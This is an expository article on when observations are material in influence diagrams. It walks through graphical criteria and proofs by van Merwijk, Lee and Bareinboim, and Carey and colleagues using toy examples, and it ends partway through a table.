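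- from the coin O to D, D' and U
- from the opener's decision D to the number V
- from V and the cards Q to the revealed card B
- from V and B to the guesser's decision D'
- from D' and Q to U.

The graph is soluble because the guesser's three observations block every path from the opener's policy node to the score. Every information link is requisite. For example, the link from the coin to the opener is requisite because the arrow O → U is an open path from the coin to the score.

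The construction for a single decision would use the info path O → U and the control path D → V → D' → U. The coin is fair, and the utility is 1 if the bit that reaches U along the control path matches the coin. If every node on the control path copied the one before it, the opener would have to see the coin to send the right bit.

But one of these nodes is the guesser's decision, and she can ignore what the opener sends. She sees the coin herself and can name the side it landed on. The players then always score 1, even if the opener can't see the coin, so in this model the coin is immaterial to the opener.

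### Making the later decision depend on the earlier one

Van Merwijk and colleagues repair the construction by giving the guesser a task she can't do well without the opener's help. In terms of the envelopes, each card is equally likely to be red or black, independently of the other card and of the coin. The guesser has to name an envelope and the colour of the card inside it. The players get one point if the colour is right and another for naming the envelope the coin picked.

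Write the coin as a bit O and the cards as two bits, Q₀ and Q₁. The opener sets V = D, the revealed card is B = Q_V, and the guesser names an index i and a bit b. The score is

U = [b = Q_i] + [i = O],

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

If the opener can see the coin, she opens the envelope it picked, and the guesser reports that envelope and its card. They always score the maximum of 2.

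If the opener can't see the coin, she opens the right envelope half the time, whatever rule she uses. The guesser can see whether the envelope was the right one and chooses her answer accordingly.

| Opened envelope | Guesser's answer | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The one the coin picked | That envelope and its card | 2 |
| The other one | The opened envelope and its card | 1 |
| The other one | The coin's envelope and a guess at its card | 1.5 |

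When the wrong envelope is open, her best answer is to name the coin's envelope and guess the colour. Their best average score is therefore ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, so the coin is worth 0.25 to the opener.

Van Merwijk and colleagues say only that the value without the coin is below 2, which is enough for the proof. They say the guesser's optimal rule is to always report the opened envelope and its card. This isn't quite right when each part earns one point, because she does better by guessing when the wrong envelope is open. Their conclusion still holds, because the players can be sure of both points only if the opener always opens the right envelope.

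The coin is now material to the opener even though the guesser can see it too. The guesser knows which card she wants to see, but only the opener can show it to her. With ten envelopes and a ten-sided die in place of the coin, an opener who couldn't see the die would pick the right envelope only a tenth of the time. The best average score would then be 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.55, so seeing the die would be worth 0.45 to the opener.

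### Trees of systems

In a larger graph, the opener's message might have to pass through many later decisions, and there must be a reason to pass it on at each one. Van Merwijk and colleagues track these reasons with what they call a tree of systems.

A system is the set of paths that the single-decision proof uses to make one observation material. It consists of a control path, an info path and, for each collider on the info path, a directed path from that collider to the decision. The root of the tree is the system for the link we are testing, O → D. If any of its paths passes through an information link into another decision, that link gets a system as a child of the root. If the child's paths pass through further information links, those links get systems too, and so on.

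In the envelope game, the root's control path D → V → D' → U passes through the link V → D'. This link's system has the control path D' → U and the info path V → B ← Q → U. The info path is open because the guesser sees the collider B. Neither path passes through a link into another decision, so the tree has two systems.

Repeated removal matters because only a requisite link can have a system. The proof therefore builds the whole tree inside the minimal reduced graph, where every link is requisite. In the original harbour graph, the only control path from the clerk's decision runs through the link from his flag to the skipper. That link is nonrequisite, so no info path could give the skipper a reason to look at the flag, and the tree can't be completed. Solubility ensures that each child's decision comes later than its parent's, so the construction always ends.

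The tree also determines the model. If a system's info path follows the arrows all the way from the observation to the utility, the decision's task is to copy the observation. Otherwise, the task is like the guesser's, with a hidden string that has one bit for each message the decision might have to pass on. At the first collider on the info path, the observation selects which bit to reveal. Any further colliders combine hidden strings by exclusive-or, as in the single-decision proof.

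### Giving each node a single role

The systems in a tree may overlap. For example, one hidden variable could lie on the info paths of two systems, so an observation meant for one might reveal something about the other. To avoid this, van Merwijk and colleagues first build their model on a larger graph in which the systems don't overlap, then transfer it to the original graph.

The larger graph can have several copies of each original node. The transfer works if the map from copies to originals is what they call an ID homomorphism, where ID stands for influence diagram. It has to meet four conditions:

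- Every copy is of the same type as its original, whether chance, decision or utility.
- An arrow between two nodes in the larger graph matches an arrow between their originals, unless both are copies of the same node.
- If a decision observes a variable in the original graph, all copies of the decision observe all copies of the variable.
- Any two copies of the same decision have a link between them.

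In the transferred model, each node combines the values of all its copies. If the hidden variable Q has two copies, its value in the original graph is the pair of their values. A decision with two copies becomes one choice of a pair, and the value of a utility node is the sum of its copies' values.

The last two conditions ensure that the agent can do the same things in both graphs. When she chooses a pair in the original graph, both parts of her choice can depend on everything she sees and on each other. The copies of the decision must therefore have the same observations, and one must observe the other. Every policy in the larger graph then corresponds to a policy in the original with the same expected utility, so if a copy of O is material for a copy of D in the larger graph, O is material for D in the transferred model. The larger graph is also soluble whenever the original is.

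The proof uses three such changes. It copies nodes until each has a single place in the tree, apart from unavoidable overlaps, such as the utility node where a system's control path and info path meet. It then adds copies so that every info path starts with an arrow out of the observation, like V → B in the envelope game. Finally, it deletes arrows that no system uses, but keeps all the information links, because deleting one would change what the agent knows.

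### Completing the proof

In the resulting model, each system gives its own reward, and the agent gets the maximum total only if she earns all of them. The proof shows what she must do at each decision to earn them all, starting with the last decision.

It relies on a lemma about what the agent can learn at each decision. Once she has the observations from a decision's own system and the systems below it in the tree, nothing else she observes at that decision gives her more information about the hidden bits behind them. She therefore can't use information from elsewhere to avoid the intended task. To be sure of the last decision's reward, she has to pass on the message she received there. Given that, she also has to pass on the message she received at the decision before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, back to D.

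At D, her task is to match O, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If she can't see O, both values are still equally likely given everything else she observes there, so no rule for D can match O every time. Her best attainable expected utility is then below the maximum, so O is material for D.

### Which links the theorem covers

The theorem also applies to a chance node that the agent can't yet see, as long as the graph is soluble after we add the link. Adding a link can make a soluble graph insoluble. If the surgeon in the earlier example sees no test result, her graph is soluble, because the GP's choice of test can't affect what she does. It becomes insoluble if we add a link from a result that doesn't include which test was run. If repeated removal deleted such a link, the observation would still be immaterial, but if the link survives, we can't tell from the theorem whether the observation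 can be material.

The restriction to chance nodes is also necessary. In the café example, repeated removal leaves the link from the first friend's choice to the second friend's decision in place, even though that link is immaterial in every compatible model. The procedure is therefore incomplete for links from past decisions, and Carey and colleagues report that nobody has proved any graphical test complete for such links.

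## Decisions that forget: the Lee–Bareinboim criterion

One night a woman hears which of two equally likely platforms her train will leave from the next morning. She knows she will forget by then, so she puts her keys in her left or right pocket as a reminder (D). When she picks a platform in the morning (D'), she can observe only which pocket the keys are in. Her utility is 1 if she catches the train and 0 if she doesn't.

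If Q is the correct platform, the arrows are Q → D, Q → U, D → D' and D' → U. The graph isn't soluble, because in the morning she observes her earlier choice but not what she knew when she made it. This leaves the path Π_D → D ← Q → U open.

### Rules that have to fit together

Her best rule for the morning depends on her rule for the evening, and the reverse is also true.

| Evening rule | Morning: left means 1, right means 2 | Morning: left means 2, right means 1 | Morning: ignore the keys |
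|---|---|---|---|
| Left for platform 1, right for 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Left for platform 2, right for 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Same pocket every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In a soluble graph, she could find the morning rule first by supposing that she chose the pocket at random. Here, every morning rule would then have an expected utility of 0.5. If she breaks the tie by ignoring the keys, no evening rule can help her. The bottom right cell is a local maximum, so she can improve on it only by changing both rules together. In large problems, this joint search can be very hard.

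The pocket affects her utility only as a message to herself. If she couldn't feel the keys, she could do no better than 0.5, so D is material for D'. Carey and colleagues use this graph to show that remembering a past decision can be worthwhile even if the decision has no other use.

Two tests from the single-decision case still prove immateriality when decisions forget. If no directed path leads from a decision to the utility, everything the agent observes there is immaterial. We can also remove nonrequisite links one by one. But some of the remaining links, even those from chance nodes, may be immaterial in every compatible model.

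### A past choice that isn't worth seeing

The café graph contains the simplest link that these tests miss. In this graph, D affects both D' and U, D' affects U, and the first friend observes nothing before choosing. The graph is soluble, but the completeness theorem for soluble graphs doesn't cover links from decisions. In this example, the cafés are called the Anchor and the Bell, and the friends now prefer the Anchor.

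| | Second friend goes to the Anchor | Second friend goes to the Bell |
|---|---|---|
| First friend goes to the Anchor | 10 | 0 |
| First friend goes to the Bell | 0 | 7 |

The first friend's choice is requisite for the second, because the path D → U stays open even after we fix D'. If the second friend can see this choice, the two have eight deterministic policies, because the first has two choices and the second has four rules for responding to them. Yet each policy leads to a single cell of the table. For example, if the first friend always goes to the Anchor, it makes no difference what the second would have done on seeing him at the Bell.

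If the second friend can't see the choice, the two friends have only four deterministic policies, one for each cell, so the best they can do is still 10. The same argument works for any four numbers and any number of cafés, so the link D → D' is immaterial in every compatible model.

### Implied variables

The separation test misses this because it allows for policies in which the first friend chooses at random. There is always an optimal deterministic policy, and under a deterministic policy his choice is a constant. Conditioning on a constant doesn't change any probabilities, so we can add D to the conditioning set, where it blocks the path D → U.

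Lee and Bareinboim generalise this with what they call implied variables. Given a set of variables S, they build a larger set ⌈S⌉ as follows:

1. Start with S.
2. Add every decision whose observations are all in the set already.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to add.

A decision with no observations enters immediately, even if S is empty. In the café graph, ⌈{D'}⌉ = {D, D'}. In the train graph, ⌈{D'}⌉ is just {D'}, because the woman chose her pocket after hearing the platform number, which isn't in the set.

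We can now run the usual separation test with ⌈S⌉ in place of S. For example, take the two colleagues who share an office heater and can both see a thermometer. Suppose the second also sees an indicator light that shows, with some errors, whether the first has switched the heater on. The first colleague sees only the thermometer. The second sees it too and knows her policy, so he can work out what she did and learns nothing more from the light. The ordinary test still counts the light as requisite, because the path from the light back to the first colleague's decision and on to the utility is open.

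This device misses some independences that result from determinism. It infers decisions from their observations but never the reverse, even when a decision reveals an observation by copying it. An anonymous reviewer of Lee and Bareinboim's paper pointed this out but didn't know whether it affected the paper's conclusions.

### Making up an observation

Implied variables aren't enough when two decisions share an observation. Suppose neither friend can see the other's choice, but both hear the same song on the radio (O) before setting out. The song is unrelated to the cafés, but it is still requisite for the first friend because the path O → D' → U is open, and for the second friend by symmetry.

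They could use the song to coordinate, for instance by going to the Anchor after jazz and to the Bell after anything else. Their expected utility would then be an average of 10 and 7. They can do at least as well without the radio by picking the song that leads to the best result and acting every day as if they had heard it.

The trick also works if the station chooses its songs according to the weather, provided both friends can see the weather. They can agree in advance on one imaginary song for rainy days and another for dry ones.

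It fails if the station plays jazz when the Anchor is closed, because the real song then gives information about the utility that an imaginary one doesn't. It also fails if the weather determines which café is better, the song depends on the weather, and only the second friend can see the weather, because the first friend then needs the song to infer the weather.

### The theorem

Lee and Bareinboim's second theorem states conditions under which agents can replace observations with imaginary ones. The theorem is hard to follow. Another of their reviewers, who found the rest of the paper extremely clear, couldn't make sense of it.

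The theorem assumes that we have already removed every link that the ordinary tests rule out. We then choose:

- a set T of target decisions, which are the ones that will lose observations
- a set K of chance or decision variables outside T that the target decisions observe and that we want to keep
- a set R of variables to drop, which has to include everything else the target decisions observe outside T
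- an ordering of all the variables in T, K and R
- if needed, a set H of hidden background variables.

The choice has to meet three conditions, where Π_T stands for the policy nodes of the target decisions.

1. U ⊥ Π_T | ⌈T ∪ K⌉.
2. Each variable in K is d-separated from H, from the dropped variables that come before it in the ordering, and from the policy nodes of the target decisions that come before it. The conditioning set is ⌈S⌉, where S contains the target decisions and kept variables that come before it.
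3. Everything the agent observes at a target decision comes before that decision in the ordering, and nothing downstream of the decision does.

The first condition ensures that the rules for the target decisions affect the utility only through the resulting choices and the kept observations. It fails in the example where jazz means the Anchor is closed, where the path Π_D → D ← O → U is open. In that example, a rule that sends the first friend to the Anchor after jazz does worse than one that sends him there equally often after other songs.

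The second condition ensures that the dropped variables don't help to predict the kept ones. The agent can then replace a real value with an imaginary one without changing the probabilities of what she will see later. The third condition puts the variables in a possible order of occurrence, so that each decision rule uses only what is already available.

Together, the conditions let us write the expected utility of an optimal deterministic policy as

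EU(π) = Σ F(k, t) Σ P(h) [Π P(r | what precedes r, h)] [Π π(d | what is observed at d)].

The outer sum runs over the values k of the kept variables and t of the target decisions, and the inner sum runs over the values of the hidden and dropped variables. F(k, t) is the probability of k when the agent sets the target decisions to t, times the expected utility in that case. F doesn't depend on the dropped variables, so they matter only through the decision rules.

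This has the same form as the formula we used to show why agents never need to randomise. The probabilities of each dropped variable appear exactly once in every term, as a factor, just as a decision rule does. So we can treat each dropped variable as if the agent chose its value, and some deterministic rule for choosing it does at least as well as the real probabilities. The agent can also fix the hidden variables in H at their most favourable values.

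The remaining question is whether the agent can work out these imaginary values at each decision with the observations she has left. For each dropped variable r, let V_r be a smallest set of variables, taken from H and from those before r in the ordering, that contains all the information they have about r. Lee and Bareinboim then define a closure operation called fix. For each target decision, it works like this:

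1. Start with the observations that the decision would keep.
2. Add all the implied decisions.
3. Add every dropped variable r for which the set already contains all of V_r, apart from any members of H.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the set stops growing.

If the final set contains everything the agent originally observed at that decision, she can reconstruct an input for her old rule and follow it. If this holds for every target decision, then by the theorem, removing all the links from R to the target decisions leaves attainable expected utility unchanged. Each of these links is also immaterial on its own, since removing only one leaves the agent with at least as many policies as removing them all.

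The choice of ordering can decide which part of the test fails. Suppose the song depends on the weather, which only the second friend sees. If we put the song before the weather, the second condition fails, because the song helps to predict the weather. If we put the weather first, all three conditions hold, but the closure fails, because the first friend can't make up the right song without knowing the weather. The theorem doesn't remove the song under either ordering, and the song can in fact be material to the first friend.

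### The test on the café graph

To drop the link from the first friend's choice to the second friend's decision, we set T = {D'} and R = {D}, leave K and H empty, and put D before D'.

The first condition holds because ⌈{D'}⌉ contains both D and D', which together block every path from Π_D' to the utility. Without the implied variable D, the path Π_D' → D' ← D → U would be open. The second condition holds because it applies only to kept variables, and there are none. The third holds because D comes before D' and isn't downstream of it.

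To compute the closure, we start with no observations for the second friend. The first friend observes nothing, so D is implied and we add it to the set. The set now contains everything the second friend used to observe, so we can remove the link.

In the train graph, the same choice of sets fails the first condition. The pocket isn't implied, so the path Π_D' → D' ← D ← Q → U stays open.

### A dinner party

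The following story is a version of Lee and Bareinboim's main worked example, which has two decisions and three observations. A woman who is giving a dinner tomorrow reads her horoscope (O), then decides whether to cook fish or meat (D). The next day, her husband chooses a wine (D'). He can see the weather (W), and he has a voicemail from her about the menu (M).

The success of the dinner depends on the weather, the menu and the wine. What he can make out from the voicemail depends on the menu, on her mood after reading the horoscope, and on how windy it is. The arrows are:

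- from the horoscope O to D and M
- from the menu D to M and U
- from the weather W to M, D' and U
- from the voicemail M to D'
- from the wine D' to U.

The voicemail seems useful to the husband, who doesn't know the menu. Even the horoscope seems useful to his wife, since it affects the voicemail and therefore the wine. All three information links are requisite, and replacing the conditioning sets with their implied versions doesn't change that. Nothing the husband knows implies the menu, because his wife chose it after reading a horoscope he hasn't seen.

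The theorem removes both the horoscope and the voicemail. Let T = {D, D'}, K = {W} and R = {O, M}, with H empty, and use the order O, W, D, M, D'.

The first condition holds because the weather, the menu and the wine are the only direct causes of the utility, and all three are in the conditioning set. The second holds because the weather is independent of the horoscope. The third holds because the horoscope comes before the menu, and the weather and the voicemail come before the wine.

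Nothing comes before the horoscope, so V_O is empty. For the voicemail, V_M consists of the horoscope, the weather and the menu.

| Decision | Starts with | Adds | Originally observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu (D) | Nothing | O, then D | O |
| Wine (D') | W | O, then D, then M | W and M |

In each row, the set ends up containing everything in the last column, so both links can go.

The calculation behind this is short. Let δ be the wife's rule, δ' her husband's, and u(w, d, d') the expected success of the dinner. Their expected utility is

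Σ P(o) P(w) P(m | o, w, δ(o)) u(w, δ(o), δ'(w, m)).

This is an average over horoscopes, so some horoscope o* does at least as well as the average. The wife can always cook what she would have cooked after reading o*, and her husband then knows the menu. For each kind of weather w, the remaining sum is an average over voicemails, so some voicemail m*(w) does at least as well as that average. When the weather is w, he can buy the wine he would have bought after hearing m*(w). The couple now use only the weather and do at least as well as before.

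If every variable has two possible values, this reduces the number of deterministic policies from 64 to 8.

The theorem lets us remove the two links together by testing both decisions at once, but we can't remove either link first. If we drop only the voicemail, the husband can't reconstruct it, because the menu might depend on the horoscope. If we drop only the horoscope, we keep the voicemail, which the horoscope still helps to predict.

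In another of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, the agent no longer sees an earlier decision and fills in an imaginary value for it using one of its effects rather than its causes.

Every link the theorem removes is immaterial, but nobody has yet shown that it removes every immaterial link. It also provides no method for finding suitable sets and orderings. Lee and Bareinboim suggest that one could try all the possibilities, and one reviewer complained that they hadn't analysed how long their tests would take.

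### Two kinds of redundancy

Lee and Bareinboim call an observation redundant if dropping it, while making each choice as often as before, does not change expected utility in any compatible model. It is redundant under optimality if losing it never lowers the best expected utility the agent can attain by choosing a new policy.

In the café example, suppose the first friend chooses a café by tossing a fair coin and the second follows him. They get 8.5 on average. If the second friend stops looking but still goes to each café half the time, their average falls to 4.25, so the observation is not redundant. It is, however, redundant under optimality, because they could get 10 by always meeting at the Anchor.

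The first kind has a simple and complete graphical test. A set of decisions and observations contains nothing redundant if and only if every decision has a directed path to the utility and every observation passes the usual separation test. The second kind matches immateriality, but the theorem gives only a sufficient condition in that case.

The difference matters for an agent that learns a good policy by trial and error. While its policy is still poor, an observation may improve its results even though the best policy does not need it. Lee and Bareinboim advise leaving such observations out from the start, so the agent has fewer rules to learn.

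Lee and Bareinboim's formal definition for the second kind covers a whole set of decisions and observations. The set is non-redundant under optimality if there is a single model in which every way of reducing the set lowers the best attainable expected utility. This is a stronger requirement than showing that each link can be material, which allows a different model for each link.

### Choosing where to act

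In an influence diagram, the decisions are given, and the only question is what the agent should observe at each. Lee and Bareinboim start from a causal graph in which every variable already has a natural way of taking its value. The agent chooses which variables to control and what to observe when setting each one. Lee and Bareinboim call this choice a mixed policy scope. Fixing a scope gives an ordinary influence diagram, and the theorem applies to it.

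In this setting, more control can do harm. In a story version of one of their examples, two technicians run a machine. The first passes on a reading but gets it wrong 20% of the time. The second can see a hidden fault that her manager can't, and she sets a dial correctly whenever the first technician passes on the right reading. On half of all days, the machine works no matter how she sets the dial, and the manager can tell from the reading which days these are.

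| What the manager controls | Probability that the machine works |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 |
| Both the reading and the dial | 0.75 |
| Only the reading | 1 |

If he takes over the dial, he loses the second technician's knowledge of the fault and can only guess. If he instead passes on the correct reading himself, she always sets the dial correctly. This doesn't contradict the result that free information never lowers attainable expected utility, because taking over the dial replaces the technician's behaviour with a rule that can't use what she knows.

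This example has 15 possible scopes. Lee and Bareinboim show from the graph alone that only two are worth trying: controlling the reading or controlling the dial, each with access to the true reading. The others either contain something superfluous or never do better than one of these two.

The freedom to choose a scope also changes which observations are available. An agent normally can't base a decision on its effects. But if she takes control of a variable in between, she breaks the causal chain and may be able to observe the later variable first. She can also always replace a link from a past decision with links from whatever she observed when making it, and do equally well. In the train example, this would mean hearing the platform number again in the morning. An influence diagram with fixed links doesn't allow this, which is why the keys are useful there.

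Lee and Bareinboim wrote for researchers who study causal bandits, in which an agent repeatedly intervenes in a system with a known causal graph and learns from the results. Later work in this field has made more progress on which variables to intervene on than on which to observe. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that control one variable at a time and can respond to what they observe. It assumes no hidden common causes and an agent that sees at least every variable upstream of the one it controls.

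Under these assumptions, they find the smallest set of variables that always includes the best one to control, whatever the model. A variable belongs to this set if it is a direct cause of the utility, or if directed paths lead from it to two different direct causes without meeting on the way. Their algorithm finds the set in time proportional to the size of the graph. In some of the largest realistic graphs they tried, it ruled out more than 90% of the candidates.

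The algorithm doesn't remove any observations. Simoes and colleagues note that Lee and Bareinboim's rules can compare only some pairs of scopes, and leave it to future work to find the smallest sets of observations that still allow the best policy.

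## Which conditions are known to be necessary when decisions forget

Lee and Bareinboim's theorem removes a link only if the observation is immaterial in every compatible model. If the theorem keeps a link, the observation may be useful in some model, or it may be immaterial in all of them for a reason the theorem doesn't cover. To show that the observation can be useful, we have to build a model in which losing it lowers the best attainable expected utility. Carey and colleagues found a way to build such models for a large class of graphs, including many in which decisions forget.

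Their smallest case has the same graph as the example of the woman and her keys. D sees a fair coin, D' sees only D, and the utility is 1 if D' matches the coin. As with the keys, removing the link D → D' lowers the best expected utility from 1 to 0.5, so the past decision is material. Neither earlier theorem settles this case, because the completeness theorem of van Merwijk and colleagues requires a soluble graph and an observation that is a chance node, and Lee and Bareinboim's first condition fails here.

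### Assumptions about the whole graph

Carey and colleagues' main result, Theorem 8 in their paper, makes three assumptions:

1. Every decision has a directed path to the utility.
2. Every observation is requisite.
3. For every observation, there is a path to the utility that stays open even for someone who knows all the other observations and decisions in the graph.

If all three conditions hold, every observation in the graph, including observations of past decisions, is material for its decision in some compatible model. The model may differ from link to link.

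To state the third assumption exactly for a link O → D, let S contain all the decisions and everything the agent observes at any of them, except O. If O is a decision, S also leaves out whatever the agent observes only at O. The assumption is that the policy node Π_D is not d-separated from U given ⌈S⌉, which is S together with its implied decisions. Since S contains D and all its other observations, any open path from Π_D must go through D to O and then on to U. In Lee and Bareinboim's terms, their first condition fails when we drop only O and every decision other than O is a target.

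In the coin example, S for the link D → D' contains only D'. The coin isn't in S, so D is not implied, and the path Π_D' → D' ← D ← Q → U is open. In the café graph, the first friend observes nothing before choosing, so his decision is implied and blocks every path. The theorem correctly doesn't apply there, because the link is immaterial in every model.

We need assumptions about every observation even when we want to know about only one, as the harbour example shows. The link from the forecast to the clerk passes every test on its own, but the forecast is immaterial to him in every model because the skipper has also read it and doesn't need his flag. The second assumption fails for the skipper's link rather than the clerk's.

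As in the proof for soluble graphs, the agent needs a reason to pass the message on at each later decision. That reason must come from an info path for the later link, so the proof needs such a path for every link it might use.

### A scout with one flare

A caravan travelling towards two wells illustrates how the new models work. Each well is equally likely to be clean or foul, independently of the other. A scout visits one of them, chosen by a coin toss (O), and finds out whether it is clean (W). He then fires a red or green flare (F). The caravan's leader sees the flare and knows which well the scout visited. She has to name a well and say whether it is clean (D). Their shared utility is 1 if her statement is true and 0 otherwise.

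The hidden variable Q is a string of two bits, one for each well, and W is the bit that O selects. The arrows are:

- from the coin O to W, F and D
- from the wells Q to W and U
- from the scout's finding W to his flare F
- from the flare F to the leader's decision D
- from D to U.

The graph isn't soluble, because the leader can't interpret the flare without knowing the scout's rule for firing it, but it satisfies all three assumptions. Each of its four links has an info path that stays open given everything else.

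| Information link | Info path |
|---|---|
| Coin to scout (O → F) | O → W ← Q → U |
| Finding to scout (W → F) | W ← Q → U |
| Coin to leader (O → D) | O → W ← Q → U |
| Flare to leader (F → D) | F ← W ← Q → U |

The exclusive-or construction, which worked for a single decision, fails for the link from the coin to the leader. It would make O and Q independent fair bits, with W = O ⊕ Q and a utility of 1 if D = Q, so that nobody could recover Q from W without O. But the scout also sees O, so he can calculate Q and signal it with his flare, and the leader only has to repeat it. They get a utility of 1 even if she never learns O, so the coin is immaterial to her in this model.

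Carey and colleagues prevent this by giving the scout more to report than his message can hold. He may have visited either well and found it clean or foul, which makes four cases, but he has only two colours to signal them with. If the leader already knows which well he visited, he can use the colour to report its condition, and her statement is always true.

Now suppose she doesn't know which well he visited. A deterministic rule for her assigns one statement to each colour. There are 16 such rules, of three kinds up to relabelling the wells, the colours, and clean and foul. For each kind, the table gives the result if the scout always fires the colour whose statement is more likely to be true.

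| Statements for the two colours | Probability that she is right |
|---|---|
| "Well 1 is clean" for both | 0.5 |
| "Well 1 is clean" and "Well 1 is foul" | 0.75 |
| "Well 1 is clean" and "Well 2 is clean" | 0.75 |

In the second row, she is certain to be right if he visited well 1 and has an even chance of being right otherwise. In the third row, he visits a clean well half the time and fires the colour for that well. If he finds a foul well, he fires the other colour, and the statement about the well he hasn't seen is true half the time.

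The best she can do without the coin is therefore 0.75, so the coin is worth 0.25 to her. It would be worth nothing if there were four colours of flare. Its value increases with the number of wells. If there are 2ᵏ wells and still only two colours, she is right with probability ½ + 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ when she doesn't know which well he visited, which is about 0.53 for 16 wells.

### Choosing paths for the general proof

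The general proof begins with a control path that goes from O to D and on to the utility, possibly through later decisions. It then chooses an info path for each information link on the control path. If O is a decision, the control path starts one step earlier, at a chance variable that the agent observes when choosing O, so that O can transmit a random value.

A past decision may have more than one info path, and some of them are useless. If we add an arrow from D to U in the train graph, so that the woman's choice of pocket also affects her utility directly, that arrow is itself an info path. In a model built on this path, she might get a reward for choosing a platform in the morning that matches the pocket. She could then use her left pocket every night and go to platform 1 every morning, without feeling for her keys. The other info path, D ← Q → U, leads back to the platform number she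 heard in the evening. If her reward depends on going to the correct platform, she needs to feel for her keys.

The third assumption guarantees that a path of this second kind exists. If the rest of S implied everything the agent observed at the past decision, it would also imply that decision, which would block every path from the decision to the utility.

### Strings that select bits from other strings

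An info path can have several colliders. In the single-decision proof, each collider is the exclusive-or of its two neighbours. Carey and colleagues instead let each hidden string select one bit from the next string, and the collider between the two strings shows that bit.

The strings have to grow quickly, because each needs one bit for every possible value of the string before it. If the first has one bit, the next four have 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The agent's task is to report the first string and the bit at each collider.

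The utility can't depend on all the hidden strings, because the info path gives it an arrow from only the last one. It therefore rewards any report that is possible given the last string. In the wells example, the leader also gets 1 for a true statement about a well the scout never visited. A report that starts with the wrong index can earn the reward by luck. This happens half the time with one collider and can happen seven times in eight with two.

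However, Carey and colleagues prove that if a report departs from the true values, some other set of hidden strings would have produced the same observations at the colliders but made the report impossible. Since every set of strings has positive probability, an agent that sometimes gives wrong reports will sometimes lose the reward. The loss may be very small, but materiality requires only that it be greater than zero.

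If several paths share a node, its value has a separate component for each path. The utility is the sum of the rewards for all the tasks, and the agent can earn every reward with certainty if she has all her observations.

### Why other messages can't replace the observation

In a graph that isn't soluble, an earlier decision, such as the scout's flare, can contain useful information that the agent at D doesn't otherwise have. To prove that O is material, we have to show that such messages can't tell her everything she needs to know about O, which the proof does by counting.

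Let the control path start with k random bits. The observations at D other than O and the info path of the next link can together carry at most n bits, where n depends on the graph but not on k. We can therefore make k as large as we like without increasing the number of bits available for hidden messages.

Suppose first that the control path goes from D to a chance node or straight to the utility. To earn all the rewards, the decision-maker has to pass on the k random bits exactly, which requires 2ᵏ different messages. Without O, she can face at most 2ⁿ different situations, so a deterministic rule can send at most 2ⁿ different messages. If k is greater than n, she must sometimes fail.

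The argument has to change if the next node is another decision, D', because the agent may already know the k bits there. The link from the coin to the scout has this problem. The leader knows which well he visited, so he doesn't need to tell her.

We can still make the coin material to him by having him choose what to report. Suppose he learns whether the well he visited is clean and has a list showing whether each well is guarded. He can fire two flares, each red or green. The leader names a well and says whether it is clean and whether it is guarded, with one point for each correct answer. If he knows which well he visited, he can signal its condition and whether it is guarded, and they always score 2. If it was too dark to tell which well he visited, he doesn't know which entry on the list to send, and he would need three flares to report the well's condition and the whole list. Their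 best expected utility falls to 1.75, although the leader still knows where he went.

In the general proof, the agent at D sees a string of 2ᵏ bits and has to pass on the bit that the k random bits select. Her message has at most k + r bits, where r again depends only on the graph. Without O, a rule for D fixes her message for each string in each of 2ⁿ situations, so each string produces one of at most 2 to the power (k + r)2ⁿ patterns of messages. If 2ᵏ is greater than (k + r)2ⁿ, there are more strings than patterns, so there are two different strings for which she sends the same message in every situation. When the random bits select a position where these strings differ, D' can't always report the correct bit.

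The preprint's count uses n where it needs 2ⁿ, which makes the number of patterns too small. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because 2ᵏ exceeds (k + r)2ⁿ for large enough k.

In both cases, no deterministic policy without the link O → D earns all the rewards. A random policy can't do better than the best deterministic one, so O is material.

### Material observations that the theorem misses

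The first two assumptions are necessary for every link to be material, because a link that violates either one is immaterial. The third is not necessary. Suppose both friends hear a song, the weather determines both the song and the better café, and only the second friend can see the weather. The utility is 1 if the first friend picks the better café and 0 otherwise. If the two kinds of weather are equally likely and the song always reveals which it is, the first friend's expected utility falls from 1 to 0.5 when he can't hear the song.

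Theorem 8 doesn't cover this graph. Its third assumption requires the song to be informative even to someone who knows everything the second friend observes. That includes the weather, which blocks the path from the song to the utility. But the first friend doesn't know the weather, so he still benefits from the song.

If we put the weather before the song, all three of Lee and Bareinboim's conditions hold in this example, and their theorem keeps the song only because the closure fails. So the closure requirement can't simply be dropped, but nobody has shown that every link it protects can be material.

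Carey and colleagues say they prove that the first condition is necessary for immateriality. Their proof covers the case where the condition fails for every observation in the way the third assumption describes. If the other two assumptions also hold, then every observation is material in at least one model. If the condition fails for only some observations, we can't tell from Theorem 8 which observations can be material.

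The second and third conditions of Lee and Bareinboim's theorem are harder to study separately. Listing the variables in an order that follows the arrows always satisfies the third condition, but the second may need a different order, because it requires that the dropped variables don't help predict the kept ones that come after them.

Carey and colleagues turn each condition into requirements that one variable come before another. If these requirements don't form a cycle, some order satisfies them all. If they do form a cycle, one can use it to find an info path and a control path that both end at the utility or at another observation. If they end at another observation, one can repeat the search from there until the paths reach the utility. This works when O is the only dropped variable, the target decisions include every decision that sees it, and the first two assumptions of Theorem 8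 hold.

So the paths needed for a model exist even in many graphs that Theorem 8 doesn't cover. But they are harder to use, because an info path may run through a variable that the agent sees at another decision, as the path from the song runs through the weather. The agent can then use that decision to pass information by a route other than the intended one.

### Hiding the observation with noise

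Carey and colleagues show how to overcome this difficulty in one graph. In the caravan example, an order (O) now names one of the wells, and both the scout and the leader can read it. The scout inspects both wells and fires a red or green flare. A logbook (C), which the leader can also read, records the order. The leader gets 10 if her statement about a well is true, plus 1 if she names the well in the logbook.

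The info path from the order to the utility, O → F ← Q → U, goes through the scout's flare and the condition of the wells. The scout sees Q, so conditioning on everything else in the graph blocks this path, and Theorem 8 doesn't apply.

In the first model, the scout's message both names and describes the well, so the leader can learn the order from him. Limiting his message to one bit prevents this, but she could still read the order in the logbook. In the revised model, the logbook therefore names the wrong well 1% of the time.

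If the leader can read the order, the scout signals the condition of the well named in the order, and the leader makes a statement about that well. Her statement is always true, and the logbook matches it 99% of the time. If she can't read the order, she has two sensible options.

| What the leader does | Expected points for a true statement | Expected bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
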